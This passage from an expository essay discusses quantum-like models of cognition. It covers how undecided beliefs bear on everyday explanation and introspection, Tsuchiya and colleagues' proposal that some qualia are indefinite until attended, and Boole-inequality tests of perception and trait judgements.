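Everyday psychology explains what people do by their beliefs and desires. For example, a woman took out a mortgage because she wanted a house and believed that her job was secure. If she had no such belief until someone asked, the explanation is false. Busemeyer and Wang's judge can punish a defendant while still in a superposition about his guilt. If she does, a belief in his guilt was not her reason for punishing him. Asked later, she might sincerely say that it was, but she would have formed that belief by answering.

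This conflicts with everyday psychology less than it may seem to. A vector that lies on an axis represents a settled belief, and the models allow most of a person's beliefs to be settled. The judge's condition is familiar too, since we would ordinarily say she had not made up her mind.

Incompatibility is a bigger threat, because the explanation of the mortgage needs the woman to have the belief and the desire at the same time. If the two were incompatible in a two-dimensional model, she could never be settled on both, just as she could never be settled on both her job and her happiness. But the modeller decides whether to treat a belief and a desire as incompatible, and order effects in opinions about two politicians are not evidence that beliefs and desires are incompatible in general.

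What introspection can reveal depends on what counts as a measurement. The models usually apply the projection rule to answers and choices that an experimenter can observe, but people also ask themselves questions. If a silent judgement changes the vector too, a woman who worried about her job last night may have settled the question then, and the interviewer only hears the result. An experimenter could test this by asking some participants to silently form an opinion of Clinton, and then asking them about Gore. If this shifted their answers about Gore as much as a spoken opinion of Clinton does, the change would come from judging and not from reporting.

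### What the models say about experience

A state vector doesn't specify what being undecided feels like. A woman whose vector lies at 45° may feel torn about her job, or she may never have considered the question. Asano and colleagues suggest something closer to feeling torn. They write that a person can be conscious of all her possible responses at once, and that the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix express how strongly these responses interfere. But being aware of two options is a definite state of mind, so it differs from having no definite view.

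Tsuchiya and colleagues apply the formalism to qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a sunset. Psychologists usually represent qualia, like concepts, as points in a space. Tsuchiya and colleagues suspect that some qualia have no definite value until the person attends to them. In their model, the state consists of what reaches the person's senses and what she is attending to, and the qualia are what a measurement can reveal. In one illustration, someone looks at many coloured patches and attends to a red one on the right. The probability that she will report the leftmost patch as blue is 0.7, but there may be no fact yet about how that patch looks to her.

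Some of the evidence comes from ratings of how similar two colours are, which depend on the order in which people see them. For nine colours, a three-dimensional quantum-like model fitted the ratings better than models that represent colours as points in a space, which needed extra parameters to handle the asymmetry. This is evidence about how people compare colours, and it is consistent with each colour looking definite throughout.

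Tsuchiya and colleagues also reinterpret experiments in which people do two visual tasks at once. While working on a hard letter task at the centre of their vision, people can still judge the gender of a face to the side, but they can't make out a disc that is half red and half green. One existing explanation is that the brain has specialised modules that process things like faces with little attention. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest instead that judgements of the letters and the disc may be incompatible. If so, judgements of letters and discs should show order effects, while judgements of letters and faces should not.

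Their most ambitious test uses an inequality that goes back to George Boole. People glimpse an object and report on two of three things: whether it is red, whether it is a circle and whether it is on the left. If it looks some definite way to each person, and reporting changes nothing, then

Pr(red) − Pr(red, circle) − Pr(red, left) + Pr(circle, left) ≥ 0.

The first three terms give the probability of a red object that is neither a circle nor on the left, minus the probability of a red circle on the left. The last term is at least as large as the probability being subtracted, so the total can't be negative.

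Peter Bruza's group found violations of this inequality when people judged whether faces looked trustworthy, dominant and intelligent. Indefinite experience could cause such violations, but so could errors in reporting. A viewer who clearly sees a red circle on the left would violate the inequality if she always got one answer wrong when reporting shape and position together, because her total would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge that such tests have loopholes, and that people may infer a trait like trustworthiness instead of experiencing it.

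Even a loophole-free violation would concern the structure of experience in people we already take to be conscious. Hoyte and colleagues make the stronger proposal that contextuality is a signature of experience. The experiment in which people chose Alice's lunch counts against this, because a classical model with definite preferences reproduces its contextual results. A short program could run that model and produce the same signature without experiencing anything.
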